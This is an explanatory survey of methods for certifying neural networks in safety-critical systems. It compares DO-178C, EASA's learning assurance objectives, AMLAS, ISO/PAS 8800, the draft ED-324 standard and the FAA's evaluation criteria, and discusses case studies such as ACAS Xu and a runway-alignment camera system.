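# Methods for assuring neural network behaviour in safety-critical certification

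## What certification asks for and why neural networks are a problem

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. An airliner cannot carry passengers without it, and cars and medical devices have their own approval regimes. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system. Aviation has had written assurance methods for conventional software since the 1980s, but they are poorly suited to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Engineers have proposed various substitutes, and they disagree mostly about what kind of evidence should persuade a regulator. Civil aviation is a good place to start because its rules are unusually explicit about what a substitute would have to replace.

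### From hazard to assurance level

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set most of the terms. Their definitions for large aeroplanes mostly match. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a rule.

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or did the wrong thing. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that a wrong or unintended action is often more serious than no action. For example, an autopilot that puts the aircraft into a dive is more dangerous than one that stops working, because a crew can usually fly without an autopilot.

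Engineers then sort these failure conditions into five classes by severity. The class sets how often the condition may occur and the assurance level, from A to E, for software that could cause it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
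| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British work around the certification of Concorde. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million hours for system failures of every kind. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided this rate equally among them.

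The FAA does not treat such numbers as goals for the accident rate, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer cannot normally argue that one critical part is very reliable.

### Why software has levels instead of failure rates

A maker can estimate how often a pump fails by counting the failures of similar pumps. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in it, rather than through wear, and every copy given that input fails in the same way. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it lets applicants use development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.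 This work must be more rigorous when the possible effect of a failure is more severe.

The probability targets therefore apply to software only indirectly. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a joint project of aircraft makers, their suppliers, the FAA and NASA, states that safety assessments treat software "on a purely qualitative basis". Nobody measures whether a level A program fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Instead, the level determines how much work the developers must do, and certification rests on the assumption that this work keeps design errors from causing the hazard.

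For software, the work usually follows DO-178C, a standard the industry body RTCA issued in December 2011. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists its parts: planning, requirements, design, code, testing, and records that trace each of these to the next. Suppose a fuel system must open a valve when a tank runs low. That requirement leads to a more detailed one with an exact threshold, then to a few lines of code, then to tests just above and just below the threshold. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code the tests ran. If some part never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

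Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, counts 71 such objectives at level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. Thirty-three of the level A objectives require someone independent of the developers, compared with 8 at level C.

Rushby finds it puzzling that the severity classes come with tolerable failure rates while the objectives all concern correctness, with more of them at the higher levels. Levels A and B differ by two objectives and some extra independence, but their tolerated failure rates differ a hundredfold. Drawing on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others, Rushby treats the evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. This makes the practice coherent, although the probability is subjective and isn't measured by testing.

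The stronger argument for the practice is its record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate that record. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. DO-178C is good at making code match requirements but protects much less against wrong requirements, which Rushby had already observed are the source of most software errors.

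### How a network computes

In operation a neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Numbers go in, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number that it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. In the most common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a negative result becomes zero:

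$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ are the inputs, the $w$ are the weights and $b$ is the bias. With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0, inputs of 3 and 4 give 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give 0. The last layer produces the output, often one score for each possible answer.

An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. Developers feed the network a training set of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and have the algorithm adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. They keep other examples out of training as a test set, to see how the network does on new inputs. Redman and colleagues add a third set, for checking the finished code on the hardware that will fly. They also expected developers to freeze the weights of the first certified networks before approval, and both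 regulators have started from the same assumption.

Even small networks have a great many weights. Five inputs, six layers of fifty units and five outputs make 13,000 of them.

### What stops working

Under DO-178C, each piece of code has a detailed requirement behind it. Developers of a neural network can state what the whole network should achieve, but they have no written requirement that explains why one weight is 0.31 and its neighbour −0.08. For some tasks, even the overall requirement is hard to state. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They reject treating the training set as the specification, even though it pairs inputs with the right answers, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs that will occur in use.

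Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any attempt to link requirements to the implementation. Developers therefore can't use those links to show that the software does what they intended and nothing else. Checking which parts of the code the tests ran is also less useful, since every input exercises all the units to some degree.

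An algorithm infers a neural network's behaviour from data, and that behaviour can be fragile. Changes to an image that no person would notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This undermines human review, which the conventional process relies on heavily, because a reviewer who looks through the data cannot see what the network is sensitive to.

Testing cannot close this gap, because there are too many possible inputs. The number of possible 64 by 64 pixel grey images, with 256 shades per pixel, has nearly 10,000 digits. Conventional software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but an engineer can read the code, see that it treats all tank levels above the threshold alike, and use one or two tests to represent the whole range. Engineers have no such basis for grouping a neural network's inputs.

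Two further problems lie outside the network itself. Aircraft designers guard against hardware faults by running the same software on several independent computers, but Redman and colleagues observe that this works only if the software is correct. Identical networks given identical inputs will make the same mistake. Developers also train networks on powerful machines, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert the result to run on a small onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle differences.

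Developers can narrow the problem by restricting the network to an operational design domain, a term familiar from the car industry that means the stated range of conditions and inputs in which the network should work. For a landing aid, the domain might cover certain runways, daylight, and visibility above some minimum. This gives testers a definite range to cover, but except in special cases the range still contains too many inputs to list, and it includes only the conditions that somebody thought of.

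To keep the old standard and replace only the tests that fail for neural networks, an applicant would need to know what each objective is for. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed alternative methods that served the intent of an objective, but Rushby complains that it mostly left the intent unstated. For example, one demanding coverage objective at level A calls for thorough testing, but it also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the branches in the code and exposes code that no requirement reaches. A substitute that delivered only thorough testing would lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing. A neural network needs a replacement for all three, and it is hard to say what would count as a replacement for the check on how detailed the requirements are.

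Few people in the field dispute that existing standards leave a gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed those standards for compatibility with machine learning and set out what a new one would need. It concluded, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, that traditional methods are not enough on their own. The final report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning components with confidence. Redman and colleagues call the existing standards necessary but insufficient. The code that carries out a network's arithmetic can still go through DO-178C like any other code.

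### A table and a camera

The size of the gap depends on the task. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that is expected to succeed TCAS II, which now tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. Their designers worked out the advice in advance as a huge table that holds a score for each possible advisory in each situation, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in far less space. In the simplified horizontal version that Christensen and colleagues study, the inputs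 include the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table is useful for assurance because it serves as a complete specification, so anyone can look up the right answer to every entry and compare it with the network's.

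Even here, "complete" has limits, because the table has entries only at grid points and real aircraft can be in states between them. A network that matches the table perfectly also inherits any mistakes in it.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical system with cameras on the nose and both wings. Networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line after touchdown and which way it points, and the autopilot steers accordingly. For the sake of the research, they assume level A. An engineer can write a precise requirement for the output of such a system, say a maximum error in metres, but no one can write down the rule that leads from pixels to the right answer, or list every view of a runway with its tyre marks, standing water and low sun. Developers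 can establish the true position for each image they record, but the aircraft will encounter views they did not record. So when a method succeeds on ACAS Xu, it may be partly because there is a table to compare the network with.

### Two families of methods

The proposed substitutes fall into two families. Behavioural exploration covers any method that examines the trained network's outputs for chosen, sampled or all inputs. It includes ordinary tests, searches for failures, statistical estimates of how often failures occur, and mathematical proofs that none exist within some set of inputs. Model-centric guidance sets written, mostly qualitative objectives for the model, its data and its development. EASA's version is learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to trained models. Applicants must show, among other things, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning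 process. EASA currently keeps components that use trained models out of levels A and B.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue for assessing neural networks by sampling rather than proof, which they believe becomes intractable beyond a few thousand units. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their scheme, an authority first sets a tolerable probability of failure and a domain of inputs. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the network's failure rate without examining its weights. They concede that a statistical result is less exact than a proof and depends on how the testers draw the sample.

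Levy and Perl present aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as a precedent, but it is a weaker one than they suggest, because aviation applies the figure to failure conditions and does not measure software against it. Their scheme would therefore require something of networks that no one requires of conventional code. This new requirement may well be justified, given how much other evidence is missing.

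Redman and colleagues cite Ricky Butler and George Finelli's older argument that testing alone cannot feasibly give the confidence that safety-critical software needs. If that argument holds, some of that confidence has to come from something besides observed behaviour, and disciplined development has a good record of providing it. But that record comes from software with explicit requirements and a design that reviewers could read, and it is unclear whether the same kind of discipline works without them.

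In practice the families overlap. EASA's objectives include tests on independent data and call for quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises. Levy and Perl's test requires a stated threshold and domain, which written guidance is meant to supply. Hardly anyone wants one family without the other, so the dispute is over which should count for more. For example, one network might pass a million sampled tests although its developers cannot account for where half the training data came from. Another might have exemplary paperwork, but a search finds a handful of strange failures. A regulator has to decide which of these problems should stop an approval.

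As networks grow, it becomes harder to choose a kind of evidence that can still distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones. The ACAS Xu networks in the early proofs had 300 hidden units, while networks that process images can have hundreds of thousands or more, which leaves far more to explore. The wording of a qualitative objective stays the same however large the network becomes. This could mean that the guidance scales well, or that it no longer provides much information.

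## Written guidance on the model and how it is developed

EASA's learning assurance is the most detailed written guidance of this kind. Aviation Today (2021) reported that, because developers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, EASA wanted to shift the assurance work to things they still control, such as the data, the learning process and the checks on both. EASA sets out learning assurance in a 283-page concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) and calls the contents a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, in the meantime, EASA applies the objectives through special conditions for individual projects.

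Issue 02 covers networks that assist a person or act under a person's supervision, but not networks that keep learning in flight. Its main objectives fall into four numbered groups: ten on planning and requirements (DA), eight on data (DM), sixteen on learning (LM) and twelve on implementation (IMP).

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes up through tests of the code and then of the whole system. EASA draws learning assurance as a W. In the first V, developers go from requirements through data to training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they convert the model into a version that runs on the aircraft, then verify that version. Conventional methods still apply at the top of the W, where developers take requirements from the aircraft's design and integrate the finished component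 into the aircraft.

### Requirements and data

For a camera system that estimates how far a landing aircraft is from the runway's centre line, the developers first write requirements for accuracy, safety, interfaces and the detection of inputs the system was not built to handle. Then they define the operational design domain as a list of parameters with ranges (DA-03). Some parameters describe the world, such as visibility and the height of the sun. Others describe the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so the system might accept a low sun only when visibility is good. EASA also lets developers train on a wider range than the system needs if that improves the model.

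Experts in the aircraft system and in the model then review whether the list is correct and complete (DA-07). No calculation can find a missing parameter. If nobody thinks of standing water, every later step will use a list that omits it, and the data may well appear complete.

The data requirements (DA-04) cover where the data came from, how accurate they are, how people labelled them, and what protects them from corruption. The developers collect, label and clean images, then divide them into a training set, a test set, and a validation set for comparing candidate models (DM-06). For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to have no data point in common with the other two. The test set can still contain images nearly identical to those in the other sets, because two frames from the same landing, a thirtieth of a second apart, are different data points.

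Under DM-07, developers should verify the data, and the hard parts are showing that the data are complete and representative. Complete data include examples from every part of the domain, and representative data include them in the right proportions. A set with a thousand images for every combination of conditions would be complete but unrepresentative, because fog would be as common as sunshine.

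One method EASA suggests for assessing completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into cells, and count the examples in each cell. With ten intervals per parameter, five parameters give 100,000 cells and ten parameters give ten billion, most of which will be empty however long the developers collect images. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, looked for practical methods. Based on its results, EASA states that developers must assess completeness case by case, and that in most cases this "requires extensive expert work and expert judgement".

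Standard statistical tests can check whether a data set is representative by comparing its brightness or times of day with those the aircraft will encounter. EASA considers these tests potentially too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests using a discriminator, a function that returns the probability that a data set comes from the intended domain. This is a sensible check, but for images the discriminator may also have to be a learned model, and somebody would then have to decide how far to trust it.

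### Training and checking the model

Before training, the applicant records the type of network, the learning algorithm, the error measure, how the initial weights are set, and the acceptable levels of performance and robustness (LM-02). EASA leaves those levels to the applicant because they depend on the use. During training, developers keep the curves that show how the error fell (LM-05) and provide evidence that repeating the process would give a similar result (LM-07). They also analyse what happens if they replace some training examples, add labelling errors or start from different random weights (LM-11). If such changes produce a very different network, the original network's good performance may have been due to chance.

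The most mathematical objective, LM-04, is that "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A network usually does better on the data used to develop it than on new data, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. The applicant has to state a limit that the gap will probably not exceed, and how probable that is. Some theoretical bounds can be calculated from just the amount of training data and a measure of the model's complexity. However, EASA concedes that these bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

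For now, EASA points applicants to bounds that come from test data and do not depend on the model's complexity. These bounds require a large test set as well as the training set. They also seem to weaken another objective, LM-14, which requires applicants to verify the promised bound using the test set, because that check is close to circular if the bound came from the same set.

LM-04 is easier to meet when someone can look up the right answers. For networks that replace the ACAS Xu table, Christensen and colleagues propose to meet it with a gap of zero. They compare the network's output with every entry in the table and store a correction wherever the two differ. This corrects errors at the grid points but not at the states between them.

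Developers first measure the trained model's performance on the test set (LM-09) and test it against each requirement (LM-10). They then check that its output stays stable under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the domain (LM-12). For robustness "in adverse conditions" (LM-13), EASA expects test cases at the edges of the domain, such as snow and fog for a camera, and some from outside it. It also expects adversarial cases, which testers choose because they might make the network fail, even if no requirement mentions them. EASA regards formal verification as promising here, but notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations.

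When a test shows a weakness, the developers revise the data or the training settings and try again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because the developers now know something about it and may fit the model to it. They may then need to collect a new test set, which is expensive. EASA does not specify how many rounds of correction can use the same test set.

### Moving the model onto the aircraft

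A trained network is stored as a file in the format of the software that trained it. To put it on an aircraft, developers first freeze it, turning the weights into constants and deleting the parts needed only for training. They then convert it to another format and often change how it represents numbers, for example to save memory. EASA wants them to identify every such step and confirm that it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, within tolerances they set beforehand (IMP-01 and IMP-04). If a change affects behaviour, as when developers remove weights to make the network smaller, they have to treat that change as part of the learning process and verify the model again.

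From this point, the developers can use DO-178C for the software and its counterpart for electronic hardware. EASA sees a gap in the existing hardware guidance because it does not address the timing of graphics processors, which many networks run on and whose timing is hard to predict.

The onboard version then goes through much the same checks as the trained model. The developers verify that the conversion has preserved the model's properties (IMP-06), examine differences between the training computers and the onboard one (IMP-07), and measure performance on the test set again (IMP-08). They test the component on its target hardware, and then with the real sensors or realistic substitutes. Finally, they review the verification itself, checking whether the tests covered the whole domain, whether the procedures tested the requirements, and whether they can explain every discrepancy.

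### What the objectives settle

Some of these objectives specify a test, and two reviewers with the same files should agree on its result. Others require reviewers to judge whether the applicant has done enough. EASA does not sort the objectives this way, but the division is fairly clear.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurable** | | |
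| DM-06 | Training, validation and test data are separate | Comparison of the files |
| LM-04, LM-14 | The generalisation gap has a stated bound, and test data agree with it | Comparison of two numbers |
| LM-09, IMP-08 | The trained and onboard models perform well on the test set | A score against the applicant's target |
| IMP-06 | Conversion has preserved the model's properties | Differences within the applicant's tolerance |
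| **Left to judgement** | | |
| DA-07 | The domain has the right parameters and ranges | Expert review |
| DM-07 | The data are complete and representative | Several methods, then expert opinion |
| LM-11 | The learning algorithm gives stable results | The choice of disturbances to analyse |
| LM-12, LM-13 | The model is stable and robust | The choice and number of test cases |

Even the measurable objectives mostly lack a pass mark. The applicant proposes an accuracy target and an acceptable generalisation gap, and the regulator accepts or rejects them. This may be reasonable, because an accuracy target that suits a landing camera would not apply to a system that predicts engine wear. But two applicants could then satisfy the same objective with very different evidence.

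EASA expects applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of domain parameters to complete verification under LM-16. If ten parameters are each divided into ten intervals, their 45 pairs give 4,500 combinations, which testers can manage. Varying all ten parameters together gives ten billion combinations. Pairwise testing could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the centre line is worn.

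Aviation safety assessments do not quantify the reliability of ordinary software. For learned components, however, EASA asks for performance metrics that let engineers estimate the probability of each failure relevant to the safety assessment. Estimating these probabilities is part of what Levy and Perl propose, although EASA does not specify how precise the estimates must be.

Few of the objectives depend on the size of the network. The amount of data developers need depends on the number of conditions in the domain, and a test score means the same for a network of three hundred units as for one of three million. Size does matter for formal verification and for the theoretical bounds under LM-04, which loosen as networks become more complex. The objectives that still work well for large networks are therefore mostly those that concern the development work or sample the outputs. Methods that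 could support a claim about every input become harder to use as networks grow.

### Making an argument: AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out how developers should build an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a claim about safety into smaller and smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Unlike a list of objectives, an assurance case gives the reasons for being confident in the safety claim. AMLAS applies to any industry.

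AMLAS divides the work into six stages: the scope of the assurance, the safety requirements for the model, the data, the learning, the verification and the deployment. For each stage, it provides a pattern for the argument, with blanks for project details, and describes the work that produces the evidence. The data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the developers have to write down why they believe theirs are. The development team also has no access to the verification data, so that nobody can tune the model to them.

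For the landing camera, a much shortened argument might run as follows (the figures are invented):

- **Claim:** In daylight, on the listed runways, the network's position estimates are accurate enough for the autopilot to steer safely.
- **Requirements:** It is enough for the error to stay below two metres in 99.9% of frames. *Evidence:* an analysis of how the autopilot responds to errors of that size.
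- **Data:** The images cover the stated conditions and carry correct labels. *Evidence:* counts for each runway, surface and sun angle, and a comparison of the labels with surveyed positions.
- **Verification:** The trained network meets the requirement. *Evidence:* its results on images that the development team has never seen.
- **Deployment:** The network still meets the requirement on board. *Evidence:* the same tests on the aircraft's computer, and trials with the real cameras.

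Setting out the argument like this lets a critic see where to attack it. The weakest line here is probably the requirement. It limits errors to one frame in a thousand, but glare could spoil thirty frames in a row, and the steering analysis may rest on the assumption that errors occur one at a time. A good test score cannot fix this problem, and a reviewer who only checked that each document existed would probably miss it.

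Like EASA, AMLAS sets no pass marks. People still decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but AMLAS requires them to give their reasons. This is an improvement only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree, because a skilled author can write a persuasive argument from thin evidence.

### The same work for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, provides this guidance for road vehicles. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the existing car standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a sensor that gives an incorrect reading of a scene.

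Its structure, as described by the consultancy exida (2025), combines the two approaches above. One clause covers the assurance argument, and others cover safety requirements, data, verification and validation, and safety analysis, much as EASA's W does. Further clauses cover the choice of AI technology and architecture, confidence in the software tools used for development, and measures during operation. Car makers therefore face nearly the same questions as aircraft makers, and the assurance argument is an explicit part of their work.

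### Where the rules stand

None of EASA's general material on machine learning was binding as of September 2026. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Like Issue 02, it covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

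EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It is the last issue planned under the current roadmap. EASA (2026) widens the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

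Industry has been writing its own standard in parallel. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation standards, set up a joint committee to produce it under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. If regulators accept it, it could become for machine learning what DO-178C is for ordinary software. The draft uses EASA's W shape and its term "learning assurance", and Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the other sources the committee considered.

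The committee has been slow to agree on the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, records about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that ended in April 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's current listing, *WG-114*, still shows the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group next meets on 7 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first users of the standard may have to work without them.

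Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries about this timetable because it wants the standard to support its own rulemaking. EASA will recognise the standard only if it serves air traffic management as well as aircraft, covers the component from end to end, and reflects practice across a wide range of industry projects.

### Why levels A and B are excluded

In Issue 02, EASA initially refuses learned components at levels A and B because there is little operational experience with the guidance and no means of compliance exists yet for some of the challenging objectives that apply at the highest levels. EASA doesn't argue that networks are inherently too unreliable for these levels, and it intends to revisit the restriction as experience grows.

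Aircraft designers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one item by surrounding it with other items. EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned component, so an applicant cannot avoid the restriction by splitting the component up. EASA sets a stricter limit, level D, for unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without right answers. One reason is that applicants would find the generalisation bounds even harder to provide.

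ED-324 gives no guidance above level C because the committee had not agreed on any. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this limit to the need for consensus in an international group that includes regulators. SAE International and EUROCAE also present it as a safeguard. Applicants must still do the usual functional hazard assessment, and if the assessment puts the component above level C, they cannot use the standard. This keeps an untried method away from the most serious failures. The first edition also excludes networks that learn in service and covers only supervised learning, where the training data includes the correct answers.

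The two limits match for aircraft but not for air traffic control, which has its own scales of software assurance. The highest level the draft standard covers there is one that Issue 02 excludes, so a ground system could fall within the industry standard but be too critical for EASA's guidance.

EASA appears to be keeping some restriction in its formal rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency describes the NPA as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and ruling out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

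### The FAA's objection

The FAA agrees that machine learning needs new methods, but it prefers to develop them through individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls for using existing rules where they are adequate, starting with lower-risk applications, and treating a network with fixed weights differently from one that keeps learning.

It also has a more basic objection to the draft ED-324, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report from its meetings with industry. In the FAA's view, the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers produce the model and too little on evaluating the model that they actually deploy. It has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to address:

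1. **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data.
2. **Behaviour:** what the model does with inputs inside its operational design domain, and what it does with inputs outside it.
3. **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions in use.
4. **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
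5. **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
6. **Data completeness:** whether the modelling data cover all the valid input values.

The applicant would turn these into requirements for the particular system and then bring evidence that the deployed version meets them.

The FAA notes in its roadmap that conventional assurance relies on designers being able to explain every aspect of a design, and that this does not carry over easily to AI. Training records show that the error went down, but not why the network gives a particular answer, so they are weaker evidence than the documents they replace, even when the developers have been just as careful.

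The disagreement is smaller in practice. Precision corresponds roughly to EASA's LM-09, expected error to LM-04, and sensitivity to LM-12. EASA covers behaviour through tests of the requirements and of inputs from outside the domain, and data completeness through DM-07. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in 2025 that their draft also takes "a performance-based approach", in which developers set thresholds and acceptable errors for the model. All three approaches require measurements of the finished model, but they differ on how much documented work must accompany the measurements and whether that work is itself evidence of safety.

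Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic may have to certify the same component twice in different ways, and that the expense could keep some useful systems off aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and more use of the existing agreement under which the two regulators accept each other's findings.

### Why tests need controlled data and requirements

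In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) maintains that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it. This is too strong if taken literally, because a network with fixed weights gives the same outputs whatever its developers wrote down, and an evaluator can measure those outputs without knowing anything about the training.

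Reviewers need records of a model's development to interpret its test score. Suppose an evaluator tests a landing camera's neural network on 10,000 images and it does very well. If the images come from fifty landings, and other frames from the same landings were in the training set, the score mostly reflects how well the network remembers those landings. If the labels are two metres off, a high score means the network has learned the same error. If the requirement does not mention wet runways, the test may contain none. A reviewer cannot discover these problems from the score, but can look for them in the records of where the data came from, who labelled them, how the developers divided them into training and test sets, and how they chose the requirements.

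The FAA's own list depends on such records. Precision compares the model's outputs with the expected outputs in the modelling data, so it is only as good as those data. Running the network would not reveal which images its developers lacked, because data completeness isn't really a property of the deployed model. Even the simplest test requires some trust in process. In slides on what counts as sufficient evidence, NASA (2024) gave the example that the software in the field must be the same as the software tested. The FAA accepts the general point, since its roadmap credits aviation's safety record to both disciplined engineering and thorough testing.

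Within learning assurance, this reply supports controlling the requirements, test data, labels and model version. It gives much less support for recording training curves or the reasons for choosing an algorithm, because the result of a well-designed independent test would mean the same without those records.

EASA relaxes its requirements for ready-made models that an applicant buys or downloads. The applicant does not have to write requirements for the training process, and the data objectives apply only to a new test set, which the applicant must assemble. For several of the learning objectives, including LM-04, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation if it is good enough. Most of the new evidence then comes from evaluating the model as delivered, which is roughly what the FAA wants in every case.

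The other learning objectives matter more when the failures of interest are too rare to measure by testing. At levels C and D, the tolerated failure rates are high enough that a regulator can learn something useful about them from a large, well-controlled evaluation. At levels A and B, the tolerated rates are a hundred to ten thousand times lower than at C, and much of the confidence would have to come from how the developers worked. The FAA's position is therefore strongest at levels C and D, which ED-324 is meant to cover first. The case for process evidence is strongest at levels A and B, but no one has yet agreed what the process should be at those levels, and there is no record to show that careful training makes rare failures rarer.

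## Trials of the guidance on real and hypothetical components

Few teams have applied such guidance to a particular component and published their work. The three most detailed attempts concern a camera system that would keep an aircraft on the runway after touchdown, an emergency brake for a simulated car, and a group of aviation neural networks on which European researchers tried out EASA's objectives. None of the evidence comes from operation, so it includes no accident data. The cases do show which problems the guidance reveals and how teams can handle an unfavourable test result in a written argument.

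### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues describe is hypothetical, but its neural network and training data exist. They used it to try out the three overarching properties that a product should have before a regulator approves it. C. Michael Holloway of NASA set out the definitions in 2019, and the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance where existing standards do not fit. The applicant argues that the product has each property and must support every premise with evidence.

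| Property | Meaning | Main premises for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete, judged against what the stakeholders want | The requirements are right, the training data suit the conditions of use, and the network works only within that scope |
| Correctness | The implementation matches its defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions | The training was sound, and the network meets its requirements on separate data, both as trained and as installed |
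| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect | The developers have found every failure condition, and some requirement deals with each |

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers cannot divide a network into parts and trace each to a requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore count as a failure condition any behaviour of the network that could contribute to a hazard, including a wrong answer on an ordinary image. They reason that if the requirements address every failure condition, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect. This argument holds only if the list is complete, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world.

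They chose the runway system from four candidates by a weighted score, in which publishability had a weight of nine and the maturity of the existing verification evidence had a weight of zero. These weights are reasonable for a study of how to build an argument, but they mean that having good grounds to trust the network was not a reason for choosing it.

### One runway and one camera

In the proposed design, each of the three cameras feeds a separate perception unit with its own network and a filter that should reject images unlike the training data. The flight management system compares the three networks' estimates of position and heading, then sends commands to the autopilot.

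The images come from a public Stanford data set that researchers recorded in a flight simulator. A simulated Cessna 208B moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport while a camera on its right wing took one picture per second, in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. The set contains 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. None shows the view from the nose or the left wing, so two of the three networks in the design have no data.

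The network is also very small. Its creators wanted to analyse it with a proof tool, so they cropped each picture, removed the colour and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels. The network has four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by the two outputs. The small size keeps the case manageable, but the case provides little evidence about networks that work on full-sized images.

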